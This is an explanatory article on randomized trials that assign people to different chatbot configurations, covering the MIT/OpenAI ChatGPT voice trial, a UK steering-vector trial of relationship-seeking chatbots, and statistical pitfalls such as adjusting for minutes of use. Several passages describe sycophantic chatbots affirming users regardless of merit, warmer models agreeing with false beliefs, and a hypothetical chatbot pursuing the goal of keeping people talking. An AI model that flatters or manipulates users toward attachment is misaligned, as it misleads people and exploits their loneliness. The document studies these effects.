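# Longitudinal randomized trials that assign people to different chatbot configurations

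## What is randomized and what the comparison can show

In a longitudinal randomized trial of chatbot configurations, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, have them use their assigned version for days or weeks, and measure how they change. A configuration is everything that determines how the chatbot behaves for a user: the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), the voice, the memory and any internal steering. The outcomes are mostly psychological, such as loneliness, attachment to the chatbot or satisfaction with friends and family. The main trials date from 2025 and 2026.

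*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week ChatGPT trial run at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. A participant signs up through an online recruitment platform, fills in a questionnaire about her life and logs in to an account the researchers set up for her. The researchers randomly assign her a chatbot with an expressive, emotionally engaging voice and, separately, a personal topic for each day. One day, she asks the chatbot to help her reflect on what she is most grateful for. She talks to it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and answers a short survey each time. Once a week she completes longer questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence (felt need for the chatbot and distress at being without it). Another participant is randomly assigned to type to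 an ordinary text-only ChatGPT about whatever he likes.

### What differs between the groups

Each group to which participants can be randomly assigned is called an arm. The ChatGPT trial had nine arms because the researchers crossed three kinds of interface (text, neutral voice, engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal, free choice). A trial that randomizes two or more features at once, so that every combination occurs, has a factorial design. This design uses participants efficiently because each person counts in both the comparison of interfaces and the comparison of topics.

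Researchers have varied nearly every part of a chatbot's configuration. System prompts are the easiest to change. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used them to make the same GPT-4o model sycophantic, neutral or challenging. A sycophantic chatbot tends to affirm the user's views whether or not they deserve it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) varied memory by giving the chatbot summaries of earlier conversations, a profile from an intake survey, or neither. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken one trait. They set relationship-seeking, behaviour that invites a personal bond, at five strengths.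 They preferred steering to prompting partly because a user can talk a prompted chatbot out of its role by asking it to act differently.

Researchers less often assign people to models with different weights. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with short conversations, varied both the system prompt and the model (GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o) in a crossed design. Researchers also randomize the assigned topic in the same way, although strictly speaking it is an instruction to the person, not part of the chatbot's configuration. Some arms have no chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the comparison group played word games for at least ten minutes a day while the others talked to a companion chatbot.

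Everything except the feature being tested should stay the same across arms, usually including the model weights, the app, the session schedule and the questionnaires. Ibrahim and colleagues also gave all three of their versions identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, so that a friendlier manner would not be mistaken for agreement. Such control is rarely complete. The two voice versions in the ChatGPT trial differed only in their prompt, but the prompt changed both how the voice sounded and what it said. Any difference between those arms therefore reflects the combined effect of both changes, which statistical analysis cannot separate afterwards.

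### Why the draw matters

Suppose 400 people volunteer for a four-week trial whose outcome is a loneliness score from 1 to 4. Half of them are going through a hard time and would end the month at 3.0 if they used version A. The other half would end it at 2.0. Version B would add 0.1 to everyone's score, but nobody can observe that effect in a single person, because each person can spend the month with only one version. Random assignment puts about 100 people from each half in each arm, so the arms average about 2.5 and 2.6, and the difference reflects the 0.1 that version B added. This works even if the researchers don't know who was going through a hard time. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the international reporting guideline for randomized trials, simple random allocation of several hundred people or more usually produces groups that are roughly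 comparable on both known and unknown factors.

A draw is seldom perfectly even. If 105 of the people in a bad patch land in arm B and 95 in arm A, the averages come out at 2.625 and 2.475, and the difference is 0.15 where the true effect is 0.1. The general rule is:

observed difference = effect + g × (share of people with the trait in arm B − share in arm A)

Here g is how much the trait itself moves the score, in this case one point. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, derive a fuller version of this equation and show that random assignment makes the added term zero on average. Researchers report a margin of error because the term is not exactly zero in any single trial. An imbalance of five people is ordinary with 400 volunteers. With a hundred times as many volunteers, the typical error would shrink from 0.05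 to 0.005.

Now suppose the chatbot has no effect on loneliness, and we compare heavy users with light users. People in a bad patch have more reason to talk, so suppose 150 of those 200 become heavy users, compared with 50 of the other 200. Heavy users then average 2.75 and light users 2.25. This half-point gap is five times the real effect in the first example, and it comes entirely from who chose to talk a lot. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy use may have caused this, loneliness may have led to heavy use, or both. The researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, which helps, but those scores cannot capture a bad patch that begins in week two.

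Comparing the arms only among people who used the chatbot equally can make this problem worse. Minutes of use are a post-treatment variable, meaning they are measured after assignment and the assignment may have changed them. In the ChatGPT trial it clearly did, with people averaging 4.35 minutes a day on the text version and 6.16 on the engaging voice version. The comparison could mislead if, again, neither version affects loneliness, but version B is more absorbing, especially for people going through a difficult time.

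| | Light users | Heavy users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 50 in a bad patch, 80 not; average 2.38 | 50 in a bad patch, 20 not; average 2.71 | 2.50 |
| Version B | 20 in a bad patch, 80 not; average 2.20 | 80 in a bad patch, 20 not; average 2.80 | 2.50 |
| Apparent effect of B | −0.18 | +0.09 | 0 |

Comparing the arms as assigned correctly shows no difference between them. Splitting participants by minutes of use makes version B seem to help light users and harm heavy ones. Both findings are false, because version B only moved 30 people who were going through a bad patch from the light-use group to the heavy-use group. Montgomery and colleagues warn that the resulting error can be in either direction and of any size, and that dropping participants who failed a check during the experiment carries the same risk. They found some form of this mistake in 35 of the 75 experimental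 articles they examined from three leading political science journals. The main regressions of Fang and colleagues adjust for daily minutes, so their comparisons between voice and text are open to the same objection.

### From questionnaires to a reported result

Attrition is the loss of participants between random assignment and the final measurement. It can undo the balance that randomization creates if one version drives away a different sort of person than another does. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, attrition was 15.7% in the chatbot arms. The standard safeguard is intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone as assigned, whether or not they complied or stayed. A participant who was assigned the voice version and quit after three days still counts in the voice arm, but his final score is missing and the analyst has to estimate it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation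 and elaboration* states that such estimates avoid bias only under strong assumptions about the missing data.

Questionnaires use different scales, so researchers often convert results to effect sizes. The most common is d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. In the same three-week trial, satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 among people with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 among people with the neutral one, which gives a d of 0.20. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the neutral arm will be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic arm about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. This is a small effect that an individual user would be unlikely to notice.

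Researchers also look for mediators, the steps through which a treatment produces its effect. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that 41% of the drop in satisfaction was mediated by a narrowing gap between how well people felt the chatbot understood them and how well they felt other people did. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* proposes that anthropomorphism, the tendency to see the chatbot as humanlike, mediates the social effects of talking to a companion chatbot. Evidence for a mediator is weaker than evidence for the effect itself, because the mediator is measured after treatment begins and is not randomized. The estimate holds only if nothing else drives both the mediator and the outcome.

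A trial with daily, weekly and final questionnaires allows dozens of comparisons, and a few will look striking by chance. Preregistration guards against picking those out afterwards, because the researchers deposit a dated plan of their hypotheses, outcomes and analyses before they collect the data. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the checklist that the commentary explains, says every trial report should include its registry entry and where readers can find the analysis plan. The commentary cites a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or omitted at least one primary outcome. A plan also affects how much confidence a finding deserves. Ibrahim and colleagues planned social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not as one of their four primary outcomes, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

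Single-session experiments and surveys of existing users address the same worries. Single-session experiments also assign people at random, but the exposure lasts only minutes. Conversations in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* ran from two and a half to four minutes. That is enough to sway a decision, but Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that slower social and emotional changes might not surface in a short interaction. Kirk and colleagues found evidence for this. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future, while a single session had no detectable effect a month later. Surveys of existing users capture natural use, sometimes over long periods, but researchers don't assign it. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, gathered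 4,076 responses through a pop-up in ChatGPT and caution that the people who chose to answer may not be typical. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year, far longer than the trials, and 439 of the original 1,182 came back. These users had decided how much to use the service and for what, so the problem of comparing heavy and light users applies in full.

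### Effect, disposition and goal

The trials directly test whether people assigned to one configuration end up different, on average, from people assigned to another. If one group becomes more attached to its chatbot, that difference does not by itself show that the underlying model has a particular disposition, meaning a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. Saying that the model has a goal is a stronger claim, because a goal is an outcome that organizes the model's behaviour, so that the model adjusts its means when circumstances change.

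If a chatbot responds to every goodbye with a line about missing the user, across many kinds of people and conversations and without being instructed to, it has a disposition. To show that it has the goal of keeping people talking, a researcher would have to change the circumstances, for instance by finding users on whom the line has no effect, and see whether the chatbot switches to something that works better. If it keeps using the same line, a fixed pattern explains the behavior well enough. Users might grow attached in either case, and their weekly questionnaires would look the same.

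Ibrahim and colleagues built all three of their chatbots on the same GPT-4o weights, so the difference in sycophancy between them came from the researchers' own set-up and does not show how models behave by default. Another part of their methods does give evidence about default behaviour. Because language models lean towards sycophancy, the researchers had to pass the neutral version's replies through a second step that removed leftover validation. Kirk and colleagues also built relationship-seeking into their chatbots themselves. To learn how far it occurs in released models, they separately scored 100 of them on 100 test prompts. This scoring needed no participants because it measured what models write, not how their writing affects readers.

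*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* randomized the model weights, which comes closer to a test of the models. Both models work under the same instructions, so any difference between them must come from the models. But the study compares them on one family of tasks in conversations of a few minutes, which is not enough to show a disposition that holds across many situations.

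## The MIT and OpenAI four-week ChatGPT trial

Fang and colleagues ran their four-week trial on ChatGPT with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. The companion paper by Phang and colleagues has the same eleven authors, with the OpenAI staff listed first. It describes parts of the set-up more fully and adds an analysis of the conversations. The team published two versions of the trial's results, in March and October 2025, which cover the same participants but draw different conclusions about voice and text.

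### The nine arms

Participants in the text arms used ChatGPT with the voice feature switched off. The others used Advanced Voice Mode, in which a single model processes and produces speech without converting it to text. The researchers used system prompts to create two personalities for this mode, one more engaging than ChatGPT's standard voice and the other more emotionally distant and professional. Nobody heard the standard voice, so a comparison between voice and text combines the effect of talking aloud with the effect of an altered personality. The researchers separately randomized whether voice participants heard Ember, which sounds male, or Sol, which sounds female.

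People in the personal arms received a daily topic, such as their most treasured memory. People in the non-personal arms received practical topics, such as how to save money and keep to a budget. People in the open-ended arms talked about whatever they liked. About 109 people finished the trial in each combination of mode and topic, and the smallest group had 99.

Several features of the design blurred the contrast between arms. Participants in the voice arms could still type to ChatGPT because of a platform limitation. The trial therefore estimates the effect of being given a voice chatbot, which may be smaller than the effect of using one all the time. If people in a voice arm typed half of their conversations, and the effect of voice grew in proportion to its use, the measured effect would be half the full effect. The researchers also left memory and custom instructions on in every mode,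 so ChatGPT could adapt to each person over the month, and participants who disliked the assigned manner could ask for another one in the settings. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, so most people in the voice arms also experienced the novelty of talking to it.

People used text for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 and the engaging voice for 6.16. The text average was below the required daily minimum of five minutes. Over 28 days, people used text for about two hours and the engaging voice for just under three. Both are modest amounts of exposure, and they differ by less than an hour.

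Participants could use their accounts as much as they wanted outside the daily session. Most did roughly the minimum, but a few did far more, which is not visible in the averages. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into ten equal groups by total time, the most common arm in the top group was the engaging voice with no assigned topic.

The researchers measured two of the four main outcomes, loneliness and socialization (contact with other people), before the trial began. They first measured the other two, emotional dependence and problematic use (compulsive or unhealthy use), at the end of week one, after participants had already spent a week with their assigned chatbot. The "starting scores" for these two outcomes are therefore post-treatment variables, and using them as a baseline could hide an early effect. For example, if the engaging voice raised dependence by 0.2 points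 in the first week and had no further effect, the engaging-voice arm would be 0.2 points higher at both measurements, and an analysis of change between them would show no effect.

### The March and October results

In the version dated 25 March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that voice had advantages over text, but that these faded with heavy use. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those assigned to voice were less lonely, less dependent on it and less prone to problematic use than those assigned to text. But people who used the neutral voice for long periods socialized less and had more problematic use than comparable text users. In their joint announcement, MIT Media Lab and OpenAI summarized the pattern as better well-being with brief voice use and worse outcomes with prolonged daily use.

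The March version also reported that assigned personal conversations were associated with more loneliness than open-ended ones, but with less dependence and less problematic use. These differences were no longer significant among heavier users. People who scored high on dependence and problematic use at the first measurement improved more with the engaging voice than with text. That measurement came a week into the trial, so the assigned chatbot may already have influenced who scored high.

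Fang, Liu and colleagues revised *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) on 2 October 2025. They report that they detected no significant effects of the experimental conditions. They emphasize instead that people who voluntarily used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever arm they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially attracted to it, also showed more dependence and problematic use.

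| | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice compared with text | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use at equal minutes; the advantage fades with heavy use | No significant effect |
| Personal compared with open-ended topics | More loneliness, less dependence and problematic use | Differences not significant after correction |
| Heavier use | Worse outcomes | Worse outcomes, whatever the assigned condition |
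| Controls named for the main analysis | Starting score, age, gender and minutes of use | Starting score, age and gender |

The last row matters most for interpreting the others. In the October version, Fang and colleagues describe a primary model that adjusts for starting score, age and gender. The March analysis also adjusted for minutes of use. Dropping that adjustment could by itself turn an apparent benefit of voice into no difference. Determining how much of the revision it accounts for would require fitting both models to the same data.

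### Why adjusting for minutes is a problem

Minutes of use are a post-treatment variable, so voice and text users who spent equal time with the chatbot are probably different kinds of people. Comparing only those users is therefore not necessarily fairer than comparing everyone.

In a hypothetical trial, two kinds of user look the same on the first questionnaire. Half of the users are settled and end the month with a loneliness score of 2.0. The other half run into trouble in the second week, such as a breakup, and end at 3.0. The chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Users in trouble talk to it for two minutes a day longer than settled users, and everyone talks to a voice chatbot for two minutes a day longer than to a text one.

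| | Minutes a day | Final loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Text, settled | 4 | 2.0 |
| Text, in trouble | 6 | 3.0 |
| Voice, settled | 6 | 2.0 |
| Voice, in trouble | 8 | 3.0 |

Average loneliness is 2.5 in both arms, which correctly shows that voice made no difference. But among the people who used the chatbot for six minutes a day, everyone in the text arm is in trouble and everyone in the voice arm is settled. Comparing only these people makes voice appear to lower loneliness by a full point.

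A regression that controls for minutes makes the same mistake with everyone included. In its simplest form, it calculates:

adjusted difference = difference between arms − slope × difference in minutes

The slope is how much loneliness rises with each extra minute of talking among people in the same arm. Here it is 0.5, because people in trouble talk for two minutes longer and score one point higher. The two arms differ by two minutes but not in loneliness, so the adjusted difference is 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1.0.

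The numbers in this example are exaggerated, but the error runs in the same direction in the ChatGPT trial. Participants in the voice arms used the chatbot 1.2 to 1.8 minutes a day longer than those in the text arms, and heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. Controlling for minutes of use therefore shifts the comparison in favor of voice. Adjusting for starting scores reduces this error but does not remove it.

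The finding that the benefit of voice faded with heavy use has the same weakness, because it comes from comparing voice and text at different levels of use. In the earlier example of 400 volunteers, a more absorbing chatbot with no effect on loneliness seemed to help light users and harm heavy ones, which is close to the pattern in the March version. That pattern could therefore appear even if voice had no effect on well-being, though this does not prove that the March finding was an artifact.

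There is a case for the March analysis. Suppose each extra daily minute makes people lonelier by 0.05 points, and talking instead of typing makes them less lonely by 0.09 points. The engaging voice adds 1.81 minutes a day, which raises loneliness by about 0.09 points and cancels the benefit. Both arms would end up equally lonely, and only an analysis that holds minutes constant would reveal that voice is the healthier way to spend a given amount of time. That would be useful to, for instance, a company that could offer voice and also limit session length.

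This scenario and the one with two kinds of user produce the same pattern, in which the arms as assigned do not differ but voice appears beneficial at equal minutes. To tell them apart, a researcher has to assume that the analysis accounts for everything that affects both minutes and loneliness. Random assignment does not guarantee this, because the trial did not randomly assign minutes of use. It does support the plain comparison between arms, which also answers the more practical question of what happens when a company gives people a voice chatbot and lets them use it as they like.

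### Reference groups, multiple tests and small effects

The March results also depend on which group the others were compared with. In a regression with three groups, the analyst chooses one as the reference, and the results show how much each of the other two differs from it. In the findings that Phang and colleagues summarize, the reference mode was text and the reference topic was open-ended conversation.

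This choice affects how people read the results, although the underlying numbers stay the same. "Personal conversations increase loneliness" and "choosing your own topic reduces loneliness" could describe the same difference between two groups, but readers may take the first as a warning about confiding in a chatbot and the second as an argument for letting users choose what to talk about. Neither group is a neutral baseline, since people in the open-ended arms also talked to ChatGPT every day and could bring up personal matters themselves.

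The choice of reference also determines which comparisons the regression tests directly. The researchers preregistered two questions: whether the engaging voice would lead to different outcomes from text and from the neutral voice, and whether personal topics would lead to different outcomes from non-personal and open-ended ones. A regression with text as the reference tests each voice against text, but it does not directly test the two voices against each other. That is the cleanest comparison in the trial because only the system prompt differs.

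Readers who check which voice differed significantly from text can wrongly conclude that the two voices differed from each other. Suppose the engaging voice lowers dependence by 0.10 points compared with text and the neutral voice lowers it by 0.07, each with a margin of error of 0.09. Only the engaging voice differs significantly from text, but the two voices are just 0.03 points apart, well within the margin of error.

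The number of tests is another reason for caution about the March findings. Two comparisons for mode and two for topic, on each of four outcomes, make 16 tests. If no configuration had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold would be 56%. Testing whether each effect changes with heavy use doubles the number of tests and raises the chance to about 80%. These figures are rough because the tests are not independent, since a lonely person tends to score badly on several outcomes. In the October version, Fang and colleagues report that the differences for personal topics were no longer significant after correction.

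The lack of a significant effect does not, however, show that the configurations were equally good for people. With roughly 327 participants per mode, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.22. Adjusting for starting scores lowers this threshold, possibly to around 0.15 if those scores predict the final ones well. The trial could therefore easily have missed an effect of 0.1, which might still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Comparisons between single arms, with 109 people in each, need an effect of about 0.38 for the same 80% chance, so the trial provides little evidence about whether, for example, the engaging voice is a problem specifically for people who choose their own topics.

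### Heavy use and loneliness

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes, including loneliness, appears in both versions of the paper and has received the most public attention. Phang and colleagues found that the heaviest users ended the month with significantly less socialization and significantly more emotional dependence and problematic use.

Although the trial was randomized, the link between heavy use and loneliness is only correlational, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. Loneliness may have led to heavy use, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both.

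Participants who reported more loneliness at the start of the trial were more likely to have emotional conversations with the chatbot. Phang and colleagues note that people's initial emotional well-being can heavily influence both how they use the chatbot and how they feel at the end.

Surveys that follow the same people over time suggest that loneliness and chatbot use influence each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes how the psychologists Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. They found that people who became lonelier tended to turn to chatbots for companionship, which could in turn worsen their loneliness. PsyPost, apparently covering the same survey, reports that people who felt more emotionally isolated at one point used chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Unlike a single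 survey, repeated surveys can show which change came first. But a worsening situation at home could still lead someone first to a chatbot and then to deeper isolation, without the chatbot contributing to it.

The trial's random assignment offers weak evidence about how time spent with a chatbot affects people. Participants assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for almost two minutes a day more than those assigned text, and the October analysis found no significant difference in outcomes. If voice affected people only by keeping them talking longer, this would suggest that two extra minutes a day do little harm. But voice may well affect people in other ways, and a two-minute difference doesn't show the effect of talking for two hours. A direct test would randomly assign people to spend different amounts of time with the same chatbot.

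### How the press reported the trial

OpenAI said the trial was "designed to identify causal insights" into how platform features and types of usage might affect users. That is accurate for the assigned modes and topics, but readers could easily take "types of usage" to include heavy use, which the researchers did not assign.

Some of the coverage presented the association as causal. Tech.co's headline, *Study Finds ChatGPT Is Addictive*, made the strongest claim. The trial measured problematic use with a questionnaire and found that heavier users scored higher, which does not establish that ChatGPT made anyone addicted. *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, a news article on the MIT Media Lab's website, stated more cautiously that higher use "may correspond with" increased loneliness.

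The Decoder reported in its headline that the voice feature draws heavy users into emotional bonds. That claim comes from a different part of the research, in which Phang and colleagues studied ordinary ChatGPT customers alongside the trial. They compared very heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of its other users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, although only a minority in either group did so. These customers had chosen whether and how much to use voice. Phang and colleagues caution that such data cannot directly connect the model's behavior to how people use it.

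The newsletter article *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* was more reassuring, saying that ChatGPT "may ease loneliness" while increasing dependence. Participants were less lonely on average at the end of the month than at the start, and they also socialized less. The article rightly notes that the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the season or something else might have caused these changes. Fortune (2026) describes a later 28-day study of 12,365 people that did include such a group, and loneliness rose among the chatbot users relative to that group.

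These accounts contradict each other partly because they use different comparisons. The claim that ChatGPT eases loneliness comes from comparing participants with themselves a month earlier, while the claim that it is addictive comes from comparing heavy users with light ones. Neither comparison uses the random assignment, which was the main reason for running a trial.

### What the conversations looked like

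One possible explanation for the October finding is that the configurations did not behave differently. If the engaging voice had been no warmer than the neutral one, it would be unsurprising that people in the two arms ended up alike.

Phang and colleagues analyzed the trial's 31,857 conversations with 25 automatic classifiers. Each classifier prompts a language model to answer a specific question about a conversation or message, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. Broad classifiers first check whether a conversation involves themes such as loneliness or vulnerability. If it does, narrower ones check for particular behaviors by the user or the chatbot. Researchers can then calculate the share of conversations in each arm that contain a given behavior.

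The engaging voice showed more emotional behavior than the neutral voice, so the system prompts had some of their intended effect. But people who used the engaging voice did not consistently express more emotion or seek more support than people who used the neutral voice, which may help explain why the two groups' well-being did not differ either.

The text chatbot showed emotional behavior more often than either voice chatbot, including the one that the researchers had prompted to be engaging. Phang and colleagues counted the share of conversations with at least one instance of a behavior, which makes long conversations more likely to count. Fang and colleagues counted individual messages instead, and the announcement by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reports that text conversations contained more emotional cues by that measure too. The classifiers look for cues in what people and chatbots say,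 so they may miss warmth in a voice's tone.

Among ordinary ChatGPT customers, the pattern was reversed. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers detected emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice as in text. The comparison with the trial is imperfect, because customers were pursuing their own purposes and the researchers applied the classifiers slightly differently. But a likely reason for the contrast is that customers choose when to talk and when to type. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet will probably type, while someone who wants company may prefer to talk. Random assignment removed that choice in the trial, and the large gap in favor of voice disappeared.

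The differences between topics were clearer but less informative, because the researchers had chosen the personal topics to elicit emotional behavior. Those topics did lead to more emotional behavior by both the user and the chatbot, but a month of such conversations produced no significant difference in loneliness or socialization in the October analysis. Daily sessions of about five minutes may have been too short for the topic to matter, or people may have treated the assigned topics as a task to complete for the $100 they received at the end. It is also possible that talking to ChatGPT about personal matters has little effect on loneliness, and the trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

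## The UK trial of chatbots that seek a relationship

In spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues had about 2,000 British adults talk for four weeks to versions of a single model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. They wanted differences between the chatbots that they could measure precisely and adjust in small steps. The ChatGPT trial had used prompts to create two voices, and participants had similar outcomes after a month with either one.

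The team's definition of relationship-seeking includes humanlike cues such as humor, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. It also includes steps towards a bond, in which the chatbot gradually discloses more about itself and shows more interest in the person.

### Training the steering vector

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it at one layer shifts everything the later layers compute, while the model's weights stay the same:

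new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the dose of the vector. Adding one copy (λ = +1) makes the chatbot warm and social, subtracting one copy (λ = −1) makes it cold and formal, and λ = 0 leaves the model as its developer released it.

To find the vector, the team had three language models write several thousand test cases, each with a user's message and two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. If a user mentions a bad day at work, for example, the first reply might claim to know the feeling and ask to hear more, while the second might list ways to deal with a difficult manager. Another model graded the cases, and the team kept the 89% that scored at least 7 out of 10. Splitting longer conversations at each turn gave 16,141 examples, and the team held back 245 of them for testing.

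Training then compares how likely the model is to write each reply with and without the vector:

margin = log(probability of warm reply with vector ÷ without) − log(probability of cold reply with vector ÷ without)

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model may drift from the original. Without a vector, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. A vector that makes the warm reply four times as likely and the cold reply a quarter as likely gives a margin of 2.77 and a loss of 0.56. Training adjusts the vector in small steps to lower the loss. About half the time, at random, it subtracts the vector instead and rewards the opposite change, so that the same vector makes replies warmer when added and colder when subtracted.

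The team trained candidates at different layers of two Llama models and judged them on how strongly the multiplier controlled relationship-seeking and how coherent the replies remained. The best candidate acts at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B. The method requires access to a model's activations, so the team had to use an open-weight model, which was much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Why the researchers did not use a prompt

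Kirk and colleagues compared the vector with written instructions given to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Raising λ by one unit increased an automatic relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale. The equivalent change in instructions increased it by 1.83 points for Claude and 0.78 for GPT-4o.

The team also simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, for instance to act more like a tool. These requests lowered the prompted models' scores by 3.9 to 4.5 points, which practically erased the treatment. The steered model's score changed by less than 0.25 points. Llama's score shifted by 4.2 points without steering, so the stability came from the steering vector and not from Llama itself. However, the team ran this test at λ = ±1.5, a stronger dose than any in the trial, and weaker doses may have been easier to override. The λ = 0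 version had no protection, so the team left it out of the main comparison, which is between the two positive doses and the two negative ones.

The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. On a standard sycophancy test, the model's score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. This seems to be a common side effect of making models warmer. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that five models retrained to sound warmer were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. People assigned a high dose in the UK trial therefore had a chatbot that was both friendlier and more agreeable, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

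### Checking the dose on people

An automatic score of warmth may not match what people perceive, so the team ran a calibration study with 297 participants. Each participant rated three prewritten conversations at different doses, then talked freely to a chatbot set to a random dose between −1.5 and +1.5 and rated that too. Six of the ratings covered relationship-seeking, such as cold to warm or robot-like to humanlike, and three covered coherence. Participants also ranked replies and chatbots.

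Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, so a step from 0.5 to 1 felt about as large to people as a step from 0 to 0.5, which matters for interpreting later results. Coherence showed no significant trend between −1 and +1 but appeared to worsen at ±1.5, so the researchers dropped those two values from the main trial.

### Four weeks of weekday conversations

The main trial enrolled 2,028 people, roughly representative of the UK in age, gender and ethnicity, and about nine in ten finished. The researchers randomized three features at once:

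- the dose (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1);
- the subject (emotional and personal topics, or debates about UK policy);
- memory (summaries of earlier conversations, or none).

This gives 20 combinations with about 100 people in each, and about 400 people at each dose. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, choosing from a menu of 25 topics, and rated it after each conversation. On Fridays they also answered questions about their attachment to it.

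In the political debates, the researchers told the chatbot to argue in favor of each proposal. Any difference between the emotional and political conversations could therefore come from the topic or from the difference between talking about oneself and hearing an argument.

In a separate trial, the researchers gave 1,506 people from the same recruitment platform a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and surveyed them again about a month later. They randomized dose, subject and memory here too, but they did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between a month of use and a single session are weaker than comparisons within either trial.

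The table gives the main estimates from the four-week trial. Differences are in points on 0–100 scales, except in the last two rows, where they are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.40 | +2.08 |
| Engaging | +5.44 | +0.55 (not significant) |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) | −4.34 |
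| Separation distress | +6.04 | +1.90 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Self-disclosure | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |
| Wish for future AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.37 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.01 | +5.42 |
| Emotional health | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.09 |
| Social health | +0.05 (not significant) | no estimate in the main text |

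Memory had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, although they clearly noticed whether it remembered them. Memory did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (+2.98). Its effect may have been small because people also rated relationship-seeking versions about nine points higher on how well they knew them, even when those versions had no memory.

### The appeal of warmth fades

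After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions, or about 3 points over the month, and rose by 0.19 points per session for the relationship-avoiding versions, or almost 4 points. So about half of the narrowing came from people getting used to warmth, and the other half from people coming to appreciate the relationship-avoiding versions. Helpfulness ratings did not change in this way.

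People's mood was 2.89 points higher on average after talking to a warm version than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

AI developers usually train models on preferences that people express within a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such training will overestimate how much people value relationship-seeking in the long run, because that is when it is most appealing. After 20 sessions, though, people still found the warm versions slightly more engaging.

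### Moderate doses had the largest effects

If more relationship-seeking always produced more attachment, the result would rise steadily across the five doses. Instead, appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. To describe this, the researchers fitted a curve with three terms:

outcome = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

They found a positive b₁ with negative b₂ and b₃ for most of these outcomes. As an invented example, the curve 6λ − 2λ² − 4λ³ gives −4, −3, 0, 2 and 0 at the five doses. The outcome improves as the chatbot gets warmer, then falls back at the strongest dose. The average difference between the positive and negative doses is 4.5 points, which does not show that the strongest dose does no better than the unsteered model. The averages in the table above can hide the same pattern.

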